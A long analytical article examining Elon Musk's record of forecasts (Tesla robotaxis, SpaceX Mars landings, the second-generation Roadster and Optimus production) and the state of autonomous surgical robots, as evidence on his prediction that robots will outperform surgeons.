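Tesla's safety report lists no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no pedestrians or cyclists hit in the 3.1 million miles up to 18 October. Using police data, Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, the chance of having none by luck alone would be about 1 in 8,000. But Tesla chose the comparison and the streets and hours in which its cars drove, and any driver would be likely to crash less on an easier route.

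The Cybercab was in eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Four happened while the cars were operating as driverless taxis, at no more than about 8 km/h. The two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Injuries in tests do not contradict the safety report, which covers the taxi service.

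In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of Tesla, concludes from the latest federal crash reports that robotaxi crashes rose faster than mileage. He also counts five cases in which remote operators intervened, and therefore doubts that the cars really drive themselves. But remote help is normal in the robotaxi industry. Waymo's staff assisted its cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides (Hubbard). The number of interventions doesn't show whether a car can stay safe while it waits for help, which is what matters.

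Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in that quarter, or 6 per million miles, counting even the slightest contact. Those figures can't be fairly compared with Tesla's, which cover different roads and kinds of incident. Neither of Tesla's mileage totals is large enough to show much about deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a fleet that drove no better than people do would probably have no deaths in 3 million miles, or even 10 million.

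On the day the Cybercab entered service, the federal safety regulator opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that a vehicle with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors meets safety standards. The notice, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency is examining how much Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. An unfavourable finding could slow the Cybercab's rollout even if the car drives well.

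### How far is Tesla from a million?

Tesla has built a working robotaxi service. The public can pay for rides in self-driving cars in several cities. Some of the cars have no supervisor inside, and the newest model has no controls for a human driver. People who said in 2019 that Tesla would never manage this were wrong.

Tesla's fleet is also only about 0.13% of the size Musk promised, or one car for every 770 promised, nearly six years after the deadline. Counting every Tesla on the Texas register would bring the total to about 1,800, or one for every 540. Waymo, which has the largest driverless fleet in the United States, has fewer than 5,000 cars. No American company has come near the scale Musk expected, so he was wrong about more than how fast his own engineers would work.

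Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to FSD in the third quarter of 2026, according to 苏, so well over a million of its customers' cars have software called Full Self-Driving. But this is the supervised version, which requires a driver ready to take over, and the 2019 plan was to remove the driver. Tesla has since taken an approach closer to Waymo's, registering its own taxi fleet and opening one city at a time.

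Tesla says its Texas factory can make more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year (苏), so building a million robotaxis there would take up to eight years. So far, Tesla has registered only about 1,100 in the state. It also plans a plant near Berlin that could make up to a million a year, starting in 2029 (IT之家). If both plans stayed on schedule, Tesla could build the millionth car around 2030.

Waymo's California fleet gives about 170 rides per car each week, based on Bloomberg's estimates for San Francisco and Los Angeles. To be as busy, a million robotaxis would need passengers for 170 million rides a week, more than half the number of trips and deliveries that Uber handled worldwide in a week in late 2025. Tesla's shareholders nevertheless approved a pay package for Musk in November 2025, worth up to $1 trillion, that includes the same target of a million robotaxis in operation, with a new deadline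 of 2035.

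## What became of the Mars landings and the second-generation Roadster?

Tesla carries passengers in robotaxis, though it runs far fewer of them than Musk promised. SpaceX has never landed anything on Mars, and Tesla has never delivered a second-generation Roadster. These two misses had largely different causes, and one is more relevant than the other to a forecast about robot surgeons, though critics often list them together.

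### Fifteen years of Mars dates

The best-known promise comes from a 2011 interview with the Wall Street Journal, in which Musk said he would put a man on Mars in 10 years, according to Boing Boing's *Mashable reviews Elon Musk’s unfulfilled 2025 promises*. The Daily Beast, describing a New York Times analysis of Musk's public statements, includes his worst case and gives the forecast as 10 to 20 years. The Times found that he had mentioned targets for Mars 19 times. These are the main ones:

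| Date | What Musk forecast | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | A person lands on Mars | 2021, or 2031 at worst | Missed the first date |
| 2016 | A Dragon capsule lands with nobody aboard | 2018 | SpaceX dropped the plan in 2017 |
| 2016 | People leave in 2024 and land | 2025 | Missed |
| 2017 | Starships land with cargo, and people set off two years later | 2022 and 2024 | Missed both |
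| December 2020 | People land | 2026, or 2024 with luck | Missed |
| September 2024 | Starships leave without people, and with people two years later | 2026 and 2028 | Missed the first date |
| March 2025 | People land | 2029, but more likely 2031 | Open, but his newest date rules it out |
| December 2026 | A Starship lands with nobody aboard | End of 2031 to end of 2032 | Open |

Dragon is the capsule SpaceX uses to take cargo and astronauts to the International Space Station. Starship is a much larger rocket that SpaceX intends to make fully reusable. The name refers both to the whole rocket and to its upper stage, the spacecraft that would go to Mars. Kelvey's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* traces the capsule plan to a talk Musk gave in 2016 and the 2022 target to a 2017 talk. Quillette (2025) instead links the 2022 and 2024 dates to the first Starship design, which Musk showed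 in 2016.

In the 2017 talk, Musk said he was "fairly confident" that the ship would be ready for a launch in about five years. He was nearly right. Starship first flew in April 2023, five and a half years later, but blew up within minutes. It did not reach orbit until 28 September 2026, about nine years after the talk, when it delivered a batch of Starlink satellites before SpaceX cut the flight short for safety, according to Scripps News' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026).

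Musk gave his newest timeline on Tim Pool's podcast in early December 2026. He said he hoped a Starship could land on Mars in five or six years, without a crew because of the risk, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). In 2017 he had also predicted the first Starship landing in about five years.

If the first ship to land carries no people and arrives in late 2031 at the earliest, people will not arrive until 2033 or later. Musk's current forecast therefore puts people on Mars later than even his 2011 worst case, and later than the dates in his March 2025 post. Those dates, as Verdict noted, depended on earlier landings going well.

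### Why a small delay can cost two years

Part of the delay in the Mars landings comes from the planets' orbits. A spacecraft can reach Mars with a reasonable amount of fuel only if it leaves during a launch window, which opens about every 26 months.

The route that uses the least fuel is half an ellipse, from Earth's orbit to Mars's orbit on the far side of the Sun. The trip takes about 260 days. Mars takes 687 days to go round the Sun, so it covers about 136 degrees while the ship covers 180. The ship therefore has to leave when Mars is about 44 degrees ahead of Earth. If it leaves much earlier or later, Mars won't be there when it reaches Mars's orbit.

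Earth gains a little under half a degree a day on Mars as they orbit the Sun, so the two planets return to the same arrangement about every 780 days. Each launch window lasts about a month, and the latest opened in November 2026, according to Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026). Faster routes need more fuel and work only around the same dates.

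If SpaceX finishes a Mars ship three months late, the ship may have to wait two years for the next launch window, whereas the same delay would hold up a Tesla robotaxi service by only three months. Some of Musk's Mars misses are therefore longer than the engineering delays behind them.

Launch windows can't explain most of the delay, though. A ship that was nearly ready for the 2022 window would have left in 2024, but SpaceX missed that window and the next one.

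After 2026, launch windows to Mars fall around the end of 2028, the beginning of 2031 and the spring of 2033. A ship that leaves in early 2031 would probably land that autumn, a little less than five years after Musk spoke, and one that leaves in 2033 would land about seven years after. His new date of "five or six years" falls between the two, so SpaceX would in practice have to be ready by the start of 2031 to meet it.

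### Refuelling in orbit

Starship burns nearly all its fuel reaching orbit, so before it can go to Mars, it has to take on hundreds of tonnes of supercold fuel there, which no spacecraft has done. *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (Greenwood, 2026) describes the plan for the Moon, which also requires refueling in orbit. Tanker versions of Starship would carry propellant up to a depot, and the ship going to the Moon would dock with the depot and fill up before leaving.

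By a rough estimate, a ship bound for Mars would need five tanker flights to refuel it in low orbit, or more if some of the fuel boils away while it waits. This assumes that each tanker delivers 100 tonnes and that the ship, its cargo and its landing fuel weigh 250 tonnes. To leave orbit for Mars, the ship must gain about 3.8 kilometres per second, and its engines expel gas at about 3.7 kilometres per second. Under the rocket equation, its mass before the burn must therefore be about 2.8 times its mass afterwards (*e* to the power of 3.8/3.7). It has to start at about 700 tonnes, of which 450 are propellant for this burn.

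Boiling is a serious problem because Starship burns methane and oxygen, which stay liquid only below about −162 and −183 °C. Sunlight warms the tanks, and the depot may have to hold its fuel for weeks while more tankers arrive. Liquids also drift in weightlessness, so the ships, each about 50 metres long, must thrust gently while joined together to keep the liquid over the tank's outlet.

In August 2025 Musk said that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever demonstrated propellant transfer in orbit, which SpaceX aimed to do in 2026 (Wall, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship Mars rocket after Flight 10 success?*). He was wrong, since spacecraft have passed propellants to each other since 1978, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). But those propellants stay liquid at everyday temperatures and the amounts were small, so he was right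 that nobody had done anything like what Starship needs.

Starship has moved several tonnes of oxygen from one of its tanks to another. After Starship's thirteenth test flight, in July 2026, SpaceX had still not tried to transfer any between two ships. In mid-November, with about six weeks left for SpaceX to meet its 2026 target, Greenwood reported that no mission had yet transferred fuel on the necessary scale.

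Other parts of the rocket improved quickly during the year. SpaceX introduced a larger, third version in May, reached orbit in September, and on 14 November caught a returning ship with the arms of its launch tower for the first time. The ship had spent about 22 hours in space and orbited the Earth 14 times. SpaceX failed to catch that flight's booster, which exploded. If SpaceX can refly its ships soon after they land, tanker flights will become much cheaper and more frequent.

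SpaceX still launches Starship far too rarely for a Mars mission. It launched the rocket four times between May and mid-November, or about once every two months. At that rate, launching five tankers would take about ten months, and the first tanker's fuel would have to stay cold for most of that time.

Engineers can't say how many tankers a Moon landing will take. Musk has suggested six or eight, while Charlie Precourt, a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, thinks it could take as many as 22 launches. A Moon lander needs more fuel than the Mars ship in the example above, because the Moon has no air to slow it down and the lander must take off again. Dinner (2026) adds in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* that the refuelling flights for NASA's Artemis IV mission would go to two separate orbits.

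A Mars ship also needs a heat shield that can survive atmospheric entry and enough control to land on its engines after falling through very thin air. SpaceX can test some of this near Earth, but it can attempt a Mars landing only about once every two years.

### The turn to the Moon

Musk gave up on the 2026 launch window for Mars before it opened. In March 2025 he wrote that Starship would leave for Mars at the end of 2026, carrying an Optimus robot. That May he put the chance of being ready at about even, and in August he called it slight. In the December Moonshots interview, he said an attempt in 2026 was "low probability" and would be a distraction.

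Musk was right to lower the odds. SpaceX sent no Starship to Mars when the window opened, and its November flight went only into Earth orbit. His March 2025 post gave the wrong date, but anyone who kept following his posts that year would have known months ahead not to expect a launch. His later, less exciting statements about a deadline can be much more reliable than the one that made headlines.

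In January 2025 Musk called the Moon a distraction and said that SpaceX was going straight to Mars. In February 2026 he announced that the company would concentrate on building a city on the Moon. According to Kommersant, he said this might take less than 10 years, compared with more than 20 for a city on Mars. A ship can reach the Moon in a few days and doesn't have to wait two years for a launch window, so SpaceX could correct its mistakes much faster there.

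SpaceX also has a paying customer for the Moon. NASA chose Starship as a lander for its Artemis programme and has already spent nearly $7 billion on landers from SpaceX and others. It hopes to return astronauts to the Moon by 2028. On the December podcast Musk said he expected a Starship to land there in late 2028, which gives SpaceX about two years to solve refuelling and first land a Starship with nobody aboard.

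SpaceX will need much of the same equipment for Mars, so its work on the Moon partly helps it prepare for Mars. But SpaceX is trying to land on the Moon at the end of 2028, and it probably won't also have a fleet ready for the Mars window that opens at the same time. That may be why Musk's new date skips that window.

### The Roadster

Buyers of the second-generation Tesla Roadster are still waiting for their cars. Musk's own first-generation Roadster has travelled beyond the orbit of Mars. SpaceX launched it in 2018 on the first flight of its Falcon Heavy rocket, which was several years late.

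Tesla unveiled a prototype of the second-generation Roadster in November 2017, at an event for its electric lorry, the Semi. It claimed that the Roadster would reach 60 miles per hour in 1.9 seconds, go faster than 250 miles per hour and travel 620 miles on a charge. Tesla planned a base price of $200,000 and deliveries in 2020. Customers could reserve one for $50,000, or pay $250,000 for one of the first 1,000 cars, called the Founders Series.

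*Tesla is unveiling the new Roadster for real this time, promise* (Lambert, 2026) lists the production dates that followed. The last row below comes from Tesla's announcement two days after the article.

| When Tesla or Musk gave the date | Production to start in | Calendar years away |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 2020 | 3 |
| July 2020 | 2021 | 1 |
| January 2021 | 2022 | 1 |
| September 2021 | 2023 | 2 |
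| May 2023 | 2024 | 1 |
| February 2024 | 2025 | 1 |
| November 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | 2 or 3 |
| October 2026 | 2028 | 2 |

For nine years, Musk's forecasts have put the second-generation Roadster no more than three years away, and it is no closer now than it was in September 2021. He did add a caveat in May 2023, saying that production would "hopefully" begin the next year but that "this is not a commitment".

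Tesla also repeatedly delayed the Roadster's demonstration. In February 2024 Musk said Tesla had "radically increased" its goals for the design and would show the car by the end of 2024. In the summer of 2025 he promised the "most epic demo ever" by the end of 2025, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk’s top 5 Tesla predictions for 2025 that didn’t happen*. He then moved it to 1 April 2026, April Fools' Day, and said the date gave him "deniability". The demonstration slipped to late April, to May or June, to August, and then to 1 October. Tesla blamed the weather for the last two weeks of delay.

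The show took place on 15 October 2026 at a SpaceX test site in Texas, almost two years after the first date set for it. The Korea Times' *Tesla's new Roadster turns in air with SpaceX thrusters* (2026) describes a white two-seater that drove upside down on a ramp, held up by suction. It also jumped over a truck and other vehicles and turned in the air, using thrusters that Tesla had developed with SpaceX. Tesla said production would start in 2028.

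The car Tesla showed differs somewhat from the one people had ordered. Tesla now says it will reach 60 miles per hour in under a second, about half the time it claimed in 2017. But its range is a little over 300 miles, less than half the original figure, and its official top speed has fallen from over 250 to over 230 miles per hour, though Musk said on stage that it would go much faster. Tesla gave no prices, but it asks for a deposit of $50,000 on the basic version and $250,000 on one with thrusters. It also offers a single-seat version with a "full flight system", by invitation only.

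Customers who paid in 2017 have in effect given Tesla an interest-free loan. If a customer who put down $50,000 that November gets the car in the middle of 2028, and could have earned 3% a year elsewhere, the wait will have cost about $18,000. Customers can ask for a refund. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reserved a car in 2018 and complained publicly in 2025 about how hard it was to get his money back. Musk replied that Tesla had refunded Altman within 24 hours.

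### Too difficult or too unimportant

Tesla could probably have built a very fast electric sports car years ago. In 2021 it began selling a version of its Model S saloon that reached 60 miles per hour in about two seconds. In 2022 the Croatian company Rimac started delivering an electric sports car that matched the acceleration and top speed Tesla had claimed for the Roadster. The 620-mile range was harder to achieve because it needed a huge battery in a small car, and Tesla has dropped that target.

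Musk also said that the Roadster could wait. In 2020 he compared it to dessert, to come after the meat and vegetables. In 2023 he called it a "small potato situation" that would make little difference to Tesla's finances. These remarks are better evidence than an excuse made afterwards, because he made them while the car was still late and Tesla's other releases were consistent with them. Between the Roadster's unveiling and its demonstration, the company brought out the Model Y, the Semi, the Cybertruck and the Cybercab.

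Starship, by contrast, appears to be a high priority for SpaceX. The company has launched the rocket 15 times since 2023, lost several in explosions and changed the design after each failure. It missed its earlier Mars dates despite trying hard, because it had to solve problems that nobody had solved before and often found the next one only after solving the last. For example, it could not learn how a ship behaves when it returns from orbit until it had put one there.

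The two causes overlap. SpaceX put the Moon ahead of Mars in 2026, so some of the further delay will come from a change of priorities. Musk made the Roadster harder to finish by announcing an option with SpaceX thrusters in 2018, and again by raising its design goals in February 2024, when the car was already more than three years late. A company can put off finishing a product indefinitely by continuing to improve it, and that may be easier when the product isn't important.

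Musk said in 2018 that he had a problem with time but that his ideas "pretty much always happen", according to Verdict. The Mars capsule never flew to Mars, and the Roadster's planned range has fallen from 620 miles to 300. Starship may still land on Mars, and Tesla may well sell a Roadster, but "always happen" is an easier standard to meet than it sounds if the goals can change along the way.

When a goal requires something nobody has yet done, a past delay caused by difficulty is the more worrying precedent for a new forecast. Money and effort help, but forecasters still can't tell how many problems remain. The surgeon forecast requires a humanoid robot that outperforms the best surgeons without help, and nobody has built one. It also needs several things to work together, much as a Mars landing needs launch, refuelling and descent. The robot must have good enough hands and judgment, and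 surgeons and regulators must have enough evidence to trust it with a patient. SpaceX could blow up its early rockets without hurting anybody on board, an advantage that a developer of robot surgeons will not have.

The Roadster is a weaker precedent for Optimus. Tesla neglected the car because Musk thought it hardly mattered to the company, whereas he expects Optimus to make up most of Tesla's value. In 2026 Tesla stopped selling the Model S and Model X to make room to build the robot. The Roadster is therefore poor evidence that Tesla's engineers can't deliver. But it does show that Musk will announce a date and take customers' money for something he is not in a hurry to make, which is a fair reason to trust his dates less.

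A high priority today may not still be one in 2028, either. Musk said he founded SpaceX to get to Mars, but the company put Mars behind the Moon once the Moon looked quicker. Tesla could likewise commit fully to Optimus and still leave surgery until much later, because its factories have plenty of simpler jobs for a robot, with no patients to injure and no medical regulator to satisfy.

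## Has Optimus kept to its own schedule?

Optimus is the closest precedent for the surgeon forecast, which depends on about a million of these robots. When Musk announced it in August 2021, Tesla had no robot to show, so a dancer in a costume stood in for it. He said a prototype would probably be ready the next year, and it was ready by the end of September 2022, when it walked slowly onto a stage and waved. That evening, Musk said people could probably buy one "within three to five years" and guessed it would cost less than $20,000, according to *Elon Musk debuts humanoid Tesla robot to cheering crowd* (Krisher and O'Brien, 2022).

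| Date | What Musk or Tesla forecast | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype | 2022 | Kept |
| 2022 | The first production models | 2023 | Missed |
| September 2022 | People can buy one | Autumn 2025 to autumn 2027 | Open, but Musk's newest date falls just after it |
| April 2024 | Tesla may sell robots to others | End of 2025 | Missed |
| 2024 | Low production for Tesla's own factories | 2025 | Partly kept. Tesla built hundreds, but they were of little use there |
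| 2024 | High production, with sales to other companies | 2026 | Missed |
| March 2025 | At least 5,000 robots | End of 2025 | Missed |
| 2025 | 50,000 robots | End of 2026 | Out of reach |
| July 2025 | Production of the third version starts | Early 2026 | Missed by about half a year |
| January 2026 | The first mass-production line starts | End of 2026 | Kept |
| October 2026 | Customers receive robots | Late 2027 | Open |
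| December 2026 | A very useful robot, made at scale | About the last quarter of 2027 | Open |

Tesla showed an Optimus prototype and started a production line on schedule, but it missed its dates for making the robots in quantity and selling them.

Musk's oldest sales forecast for Optimus has held up best. In 2022 he allowed five years, so if deliveries start at the end of 2027, they will be about three months late. By 2024 he had two more years of work to base his forecasts on, but he gave earlier dates and missed them.

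Tesla missed its 2025 target because of hardware problems. In March, Musk told staff he wanted at least 5,000 robots that year, up from a few dozen in 2024, according to heise online's *Optimus Bot*. By the end of May, Tesla had built close to 1,000 and had parts for 1,200, but it stopped ordering more while it redesigned the robot, DIGITIMES reported. The joint motors overheated, the transmissions wore out early and the battery ran down too soon. The head of the program left around the same time, and the robot had yet to prove useful in Tesla's factories, according to Electrek's *Tesla Optimus is in shambles as head of program exits, production delayed*.

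TrendForce cites reports that Tesla cut the year's goal to 2,000. Quartz reported that output was still in the "hundreds" that summer, which fits DIGITIMES' figure. These numbers are approximate because they come from suppliers and unnamed insiders, but none is close to 5,000 or suggests that Tesla was on course for the 50,000 that Longport says it had planned for 2026.

### What Tesla built in 2026

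On 20 January 2026, two weeks after the Moonshots interview came out, Musk wrote on X that early production of Optimus and the Cybercab would be "agonizingly slow" but would "eventually end up being insanely fast". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* that Musk argued that production speeds up more slowly when a product has more new parts and steps, and that almost everything in Optimus is new.

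Musk calls this pattern an S-curve. Output stays low while engineers find the faults in each new part and machine, because one missing or defective part can delay a whole robot. Output then climbs steeply and levels off when the production line reaches capacity.

Musk repeated the warning in July, when Tesla (2026) told investors that it would "soon" start production. He called Optimus the hardest product to scale that Tesla had ever made. A new electric car can use existing suppliers for its wheels, mirrors and windshield, but he said no supply chain existed for Optimus. He expected the slow early stage of production to last a long time.

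Tesla said in its October update that production had started in Fremont, California, on the site of the old Model S and Model X line. It called the operation an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). Musk said on the earnings call that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line that could make a million robots a year, and that reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026).

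The best figures for actual output come from a report by The Information, summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla went from making a few dozen robots a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000 a week, or about a million a year.

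Those figures rule out 50,000 robots in 2026. Even if Tesla had reached 1,000 a week at the start of September and stayed there, it would finish the year with fewer than 20,000. The figures also support Musk's January warning, since several hundred a week is only about 2% of the rate he wants. But Tesla increased its output roughly tenfold between the spring and August, which is progress for a product that had barely left the laboratory.

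Most of these robots stay inside Tesla for testing, training and collecting data. They are the third version of Optimus, and according to The Information, Tesla does not plan to sell that version. The version it will sell must first pass stricter durability and reliability tests. At the December shareholder meeting, Tesla called the robots from the Fremont line its first of production quality, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Both accounts can be true if the line is ready to make a robot for sale before Tesla has finished designing one.

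### What can it do without help?

Tesla's demonstrations have always been hard to judge, because a person with a headset and gloves can control a humanoid while out of sight. At the 2022 event, the robot walked without a tether for the first time on stage, but Tesla showed it carrying boxes only on video. In December 2025, an Optimus handing out water bottles in Miami raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported. To many viewers, the gesture looked as if an operator had just taken off a headset. The video can't prove that a person was controlling the robot, but it is a reason to discount any demonstration where Tesla doesn't say who is in control.

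The Optimus robots in Tesla's factories work in tightly controlled, supervised areas, and engineers program them for particular tasks. Musk's remark in July that no humanoid could yet do general tasks on its own applied to Optimus too. It could not do an unfamiliar job just from being asked or shown a video of it. Musk said Optimus would be the first humanoid to do this, conceding that it still could not seven months after the surgeon forecast.

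### Why hands are difficult

Tesla's engineers chose a hand with four fingers and a thumb, moved by cables that work somewhat like tendons. When Tesla showed the prototype, the robotics expert Cynthia Yeung pointed out that warehouse robots use pincers with two or three fingers for good reason. Four years later, the hand was still delaying the robot. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Musk postponed customer deliveries to late 2027 because of the hands, durability and AI.

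The requirements for the robot's hand conflict. Musk explained on an earnings call that a hand must withstand heavy wear and still be "squishy enough to pick up delicate objects", according to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*, a CNN report. Its touch sensors must also survive repeated motion. A soft covering helps a hand grip an egg but wears faster than metal. Sensors detect more near the surface, where every grip rubs and presses them.

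A working hand that closes every ten seconds for 16 hours a day makes about 5,800 grips a day, or 2.1 million a year. Unlike human skin, a robot's covering doesn't repair itself overnight.

The motors are also a problem because there is so little room for them. A motor holding a weight in place does no useful work but still draws current and gives off heat. In a typical motor, the heat rises with the square of the force, so holding twice the weight produces four times as much heat. Gears let a small motor exert more force, but they add friction and more parts that wear out.

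RJ Scaringe, who runs the electric-car maker Rivian and chairs the factory-robot company Mind Robotics, objects to the cost. Engineers call each independent movement a machine can make a degree of freedom. A finger joint that bends has one, and a joint that also moves sideways has two. Scaringe told CNN that each degree of freedom needs a motor, an actuator, a gearbox and an electronic drive. Mind Robotics tries to keep the number of joints low and leaves out legs, which he considers unnecessary on a factory floor. As a competitor, he has an interest in the argument, but that doesn't change the number of parts required.

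In 2024 Musk said the next Optimus hand would have 22 degrees of freedom, or 44 for a pair. If each degree of freedom cost $100, a low figure used only for illustration, they would account for $4,400 of the $20,000 he guessed for the whole robot. Tesla now says the robot's manufacturing cost is approaching that of the Cybercab, according to 凤凰网. Tesla sells the Cybercab from $29,990.

More joints also mean more breakdowns. Suppose each of the 44 joints has a 99% chance of lasting a year, and they fail independently. The chance that every joint in both hands lasts the year is 0.99 to the power of 44, or about 64%. To raise that to 96%, each joint would need a 99.9% chance. Engineers therefore have to make every part of a complicated hand far more reliable than the same part in a simple gripper.

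At the shareholder meeting, a questioner asked about the supply of precision gears, since Tesla would need many millions of them to build a million robots. Musk answered that the company was developing new manufacturing methods, but he did not name any suppliers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

### Moravec's paradox

Good hands would still need software to control them. In 1988 Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at walking and grasping. He explained this observation, which became known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, and people do both without noticing how. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard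 because people are not especially good at it.

A person picking up a wet glass judges its weight, feels it begin to slip and tightens their grip within a fraction of a second. They couldn't write down the rule they followed, so a programmer can't simply copy it into a robot.

Modern AI gets around this by learning from examples instead of rules, but it needs a great many of them. Language models learned from the internet's text, and Tesla's driving software learned from data from millions of customers' cars. Musk says Tesla lacks comparable data for Optimus and needs 10,000 to 20,000 robots practising in what it calls the Optimus Academy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). At 500 robots a week, Tesla would take about five to nine months just to build them.

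Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, explained the training plan on the July call. Optimus would first learn by watching factory workers and internet videos. A dedicated team would then add a smaller number of very good demonstrations. Finally, the robots in the Academy would attempt tasks themselves and learn from their successes and failures through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success.

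The last stage matters most for the hands. A video shows where fingers go but not how hard they press, so the robot has to learn that by touching things. Engineers can speed up practice with simulation, but slippery and deformable objects are hard to simulate accurately.

Moravec's paradox describes what has been hard for robots so far and doesn't limit what they can learn. Several companies' humanoids already walk well, which was half of his example. Grasping has improved more slowly, and a surgeon's work depends mostly on the hands.

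### The case for building humanoids anyway

People design stairs, door handles, tools and kitchens for human bodies. A robot of the same shape could in principle use all of them, so a manufacturer could make one model for thousands of jobs and spread its development costs over millions of sales. Another reason, according to Elluswamy, is that a robot with human proportions can learn from recordings of people. A two-fingered robot on wheels could learn much less from watching someone fold a shirt.

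Many roboticists still prefer specialised machines. The head of one robotics company told CNN anonymously that he would use wheels on flat floors and four legs on rough ground, and he doubted that five was the right number of fingers. These objections to humanoid robots are strong for a factory that needs the same movement all day, but weaker for a home, where the tasks change every few minutes.

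Some investors agree with Musk about the size of the market. Barclays forecasts $200 billion for humanoid robots by 2035, and Morgan Stanley forecasts $5 trillion by 2050. The market would have to grow about 24% a year for 15 years to get from the first figure to the second. Both banks are estimating what customers may spend, which isn't evidence that engineers have solved the problem of building the robot's hand. If Barclays means annual sales and a robot costs $30,000, its forecast amounts to fewer than seven million robots from all manufacturers in 2035, seven years after Musk's surgeons are due.

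Lambert says the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics face the same difficulties with their humanoid robots as Tesla does with Optimus. That makes Optimus's delays look less like mismanagement, but it also makes a sudden breakthrough at Tesla harder to count on, because capable competitors have been looking for one too.

### How much time is left for the surgeon forecast?

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he expected "a very useful robot and one that is made at scale" in roughly the last quarter of 2027. He said Tesla would begin delivering robots to other companies around the end of that year, at first for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work. He also suggested that Optimus could reach homes in about a year. Tesla reports no revenue from Optimus today, but Musk suggested it might eventually bring in 80% of the company's revenue.

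Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, points out that this date matches the one from October, so it had not slipped again in six weeks. But Musk did not say how many robots "at scale" means, and Tesla's report still shows a dash instead of a figure for Optimus's capacity.

If Tesla meets the new date, it will have 12 to 15 months to turn its first useful robot into one that is better than every surgeon by the end of 2028. Musk's extra year of margin would make that 24 to 27 months. Tesla took more than five years to go from its first test release of supervised city driving to robotaxis with no monitor aboard, and those cars already had reliable hardware.

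Tesla could, in theory, just about build enough robots. Those built before it has a good enough hand probably won't count, because Tesla can't upgrade hands remotely as it can software. To outnumber the world's surgeons, it would then have to build about a million suitable robots in 2028 alone, which means running the Fremont line at full speed all year. Musk said in October 2026 that reaching that speed would take a year or more, so his own schedule leaves almost no room for delay.

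If the ramp took two years instead, with output growing at a steady percentage from 500 robots a week, Fremont would make roughly 640,000 in 2028. That is fewer than two robots for every three surgeons, even if every robot could perform surgery. Tesla has been late on an easier ramp before. It planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017 and reached that rate the following summer.

Tesla has begun building a second robot factory in Austin, where Musk hopes to make ten million fourth-version Optimus robots a year. He called that figure aspirational and said production was "insanely difficult to scale". He has also argued that today's suppliers cannot provide enough chips for Optimus at scale. His proposed solution is the Terafab, a chip plant that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build together. Its target for volume production is late 2028, when the surgeon forecast falls due.

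## How close are robots to operating without a surgeon?

Even if Tesla fixed the hands and built a million robots in time, it would still need software that can operate on a living person. Research teams have been working on that problem with other robots, most of which look nothing like Optimus. Their results provide a way to judge the surgeon forecast separately from Musk's record of missed deadlines.

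### Who is in control?

In most robotic surgery, a surgeon performs the operation using the robot as a tool. With the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, the surgeon makes all the decisions and works from a console, watching a magnified view from inside the patient and moving a pair of hand controls. The robot's arms copy those movements more steadily and on a smaller scale, through small cuts in the skin.

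In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023, and placed them on a five-level scale of autonomy.

| Level | What the robot does | Example | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only as the surgeon steers it | Da Vinci | 42 |
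| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the particular patient and carries it out under supervision | TSolution One, which mills bone for artificial joints | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs whole operations with very little human help | None | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates with no human involved | None | 0 |

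Of the other two robots at level 3, one takes samples from the prostate and the other harvests hair follicles for transplants. In all three cases, a surgeon reviews the robot's plan before it acts.

Experts sometimes disagree about how autonomous a robot is. *Surgery 4.0* rates bone milling at level 4, because the robot removes the bone itself, while Lee and colleagues rate it at level 3. But both describe the surgeon approving a plan and then watching the robot follow it. Musk's forecast requires more than this, because a robot that outperforms the best surgeons must complete a whole operation and deal with whatever it finds.

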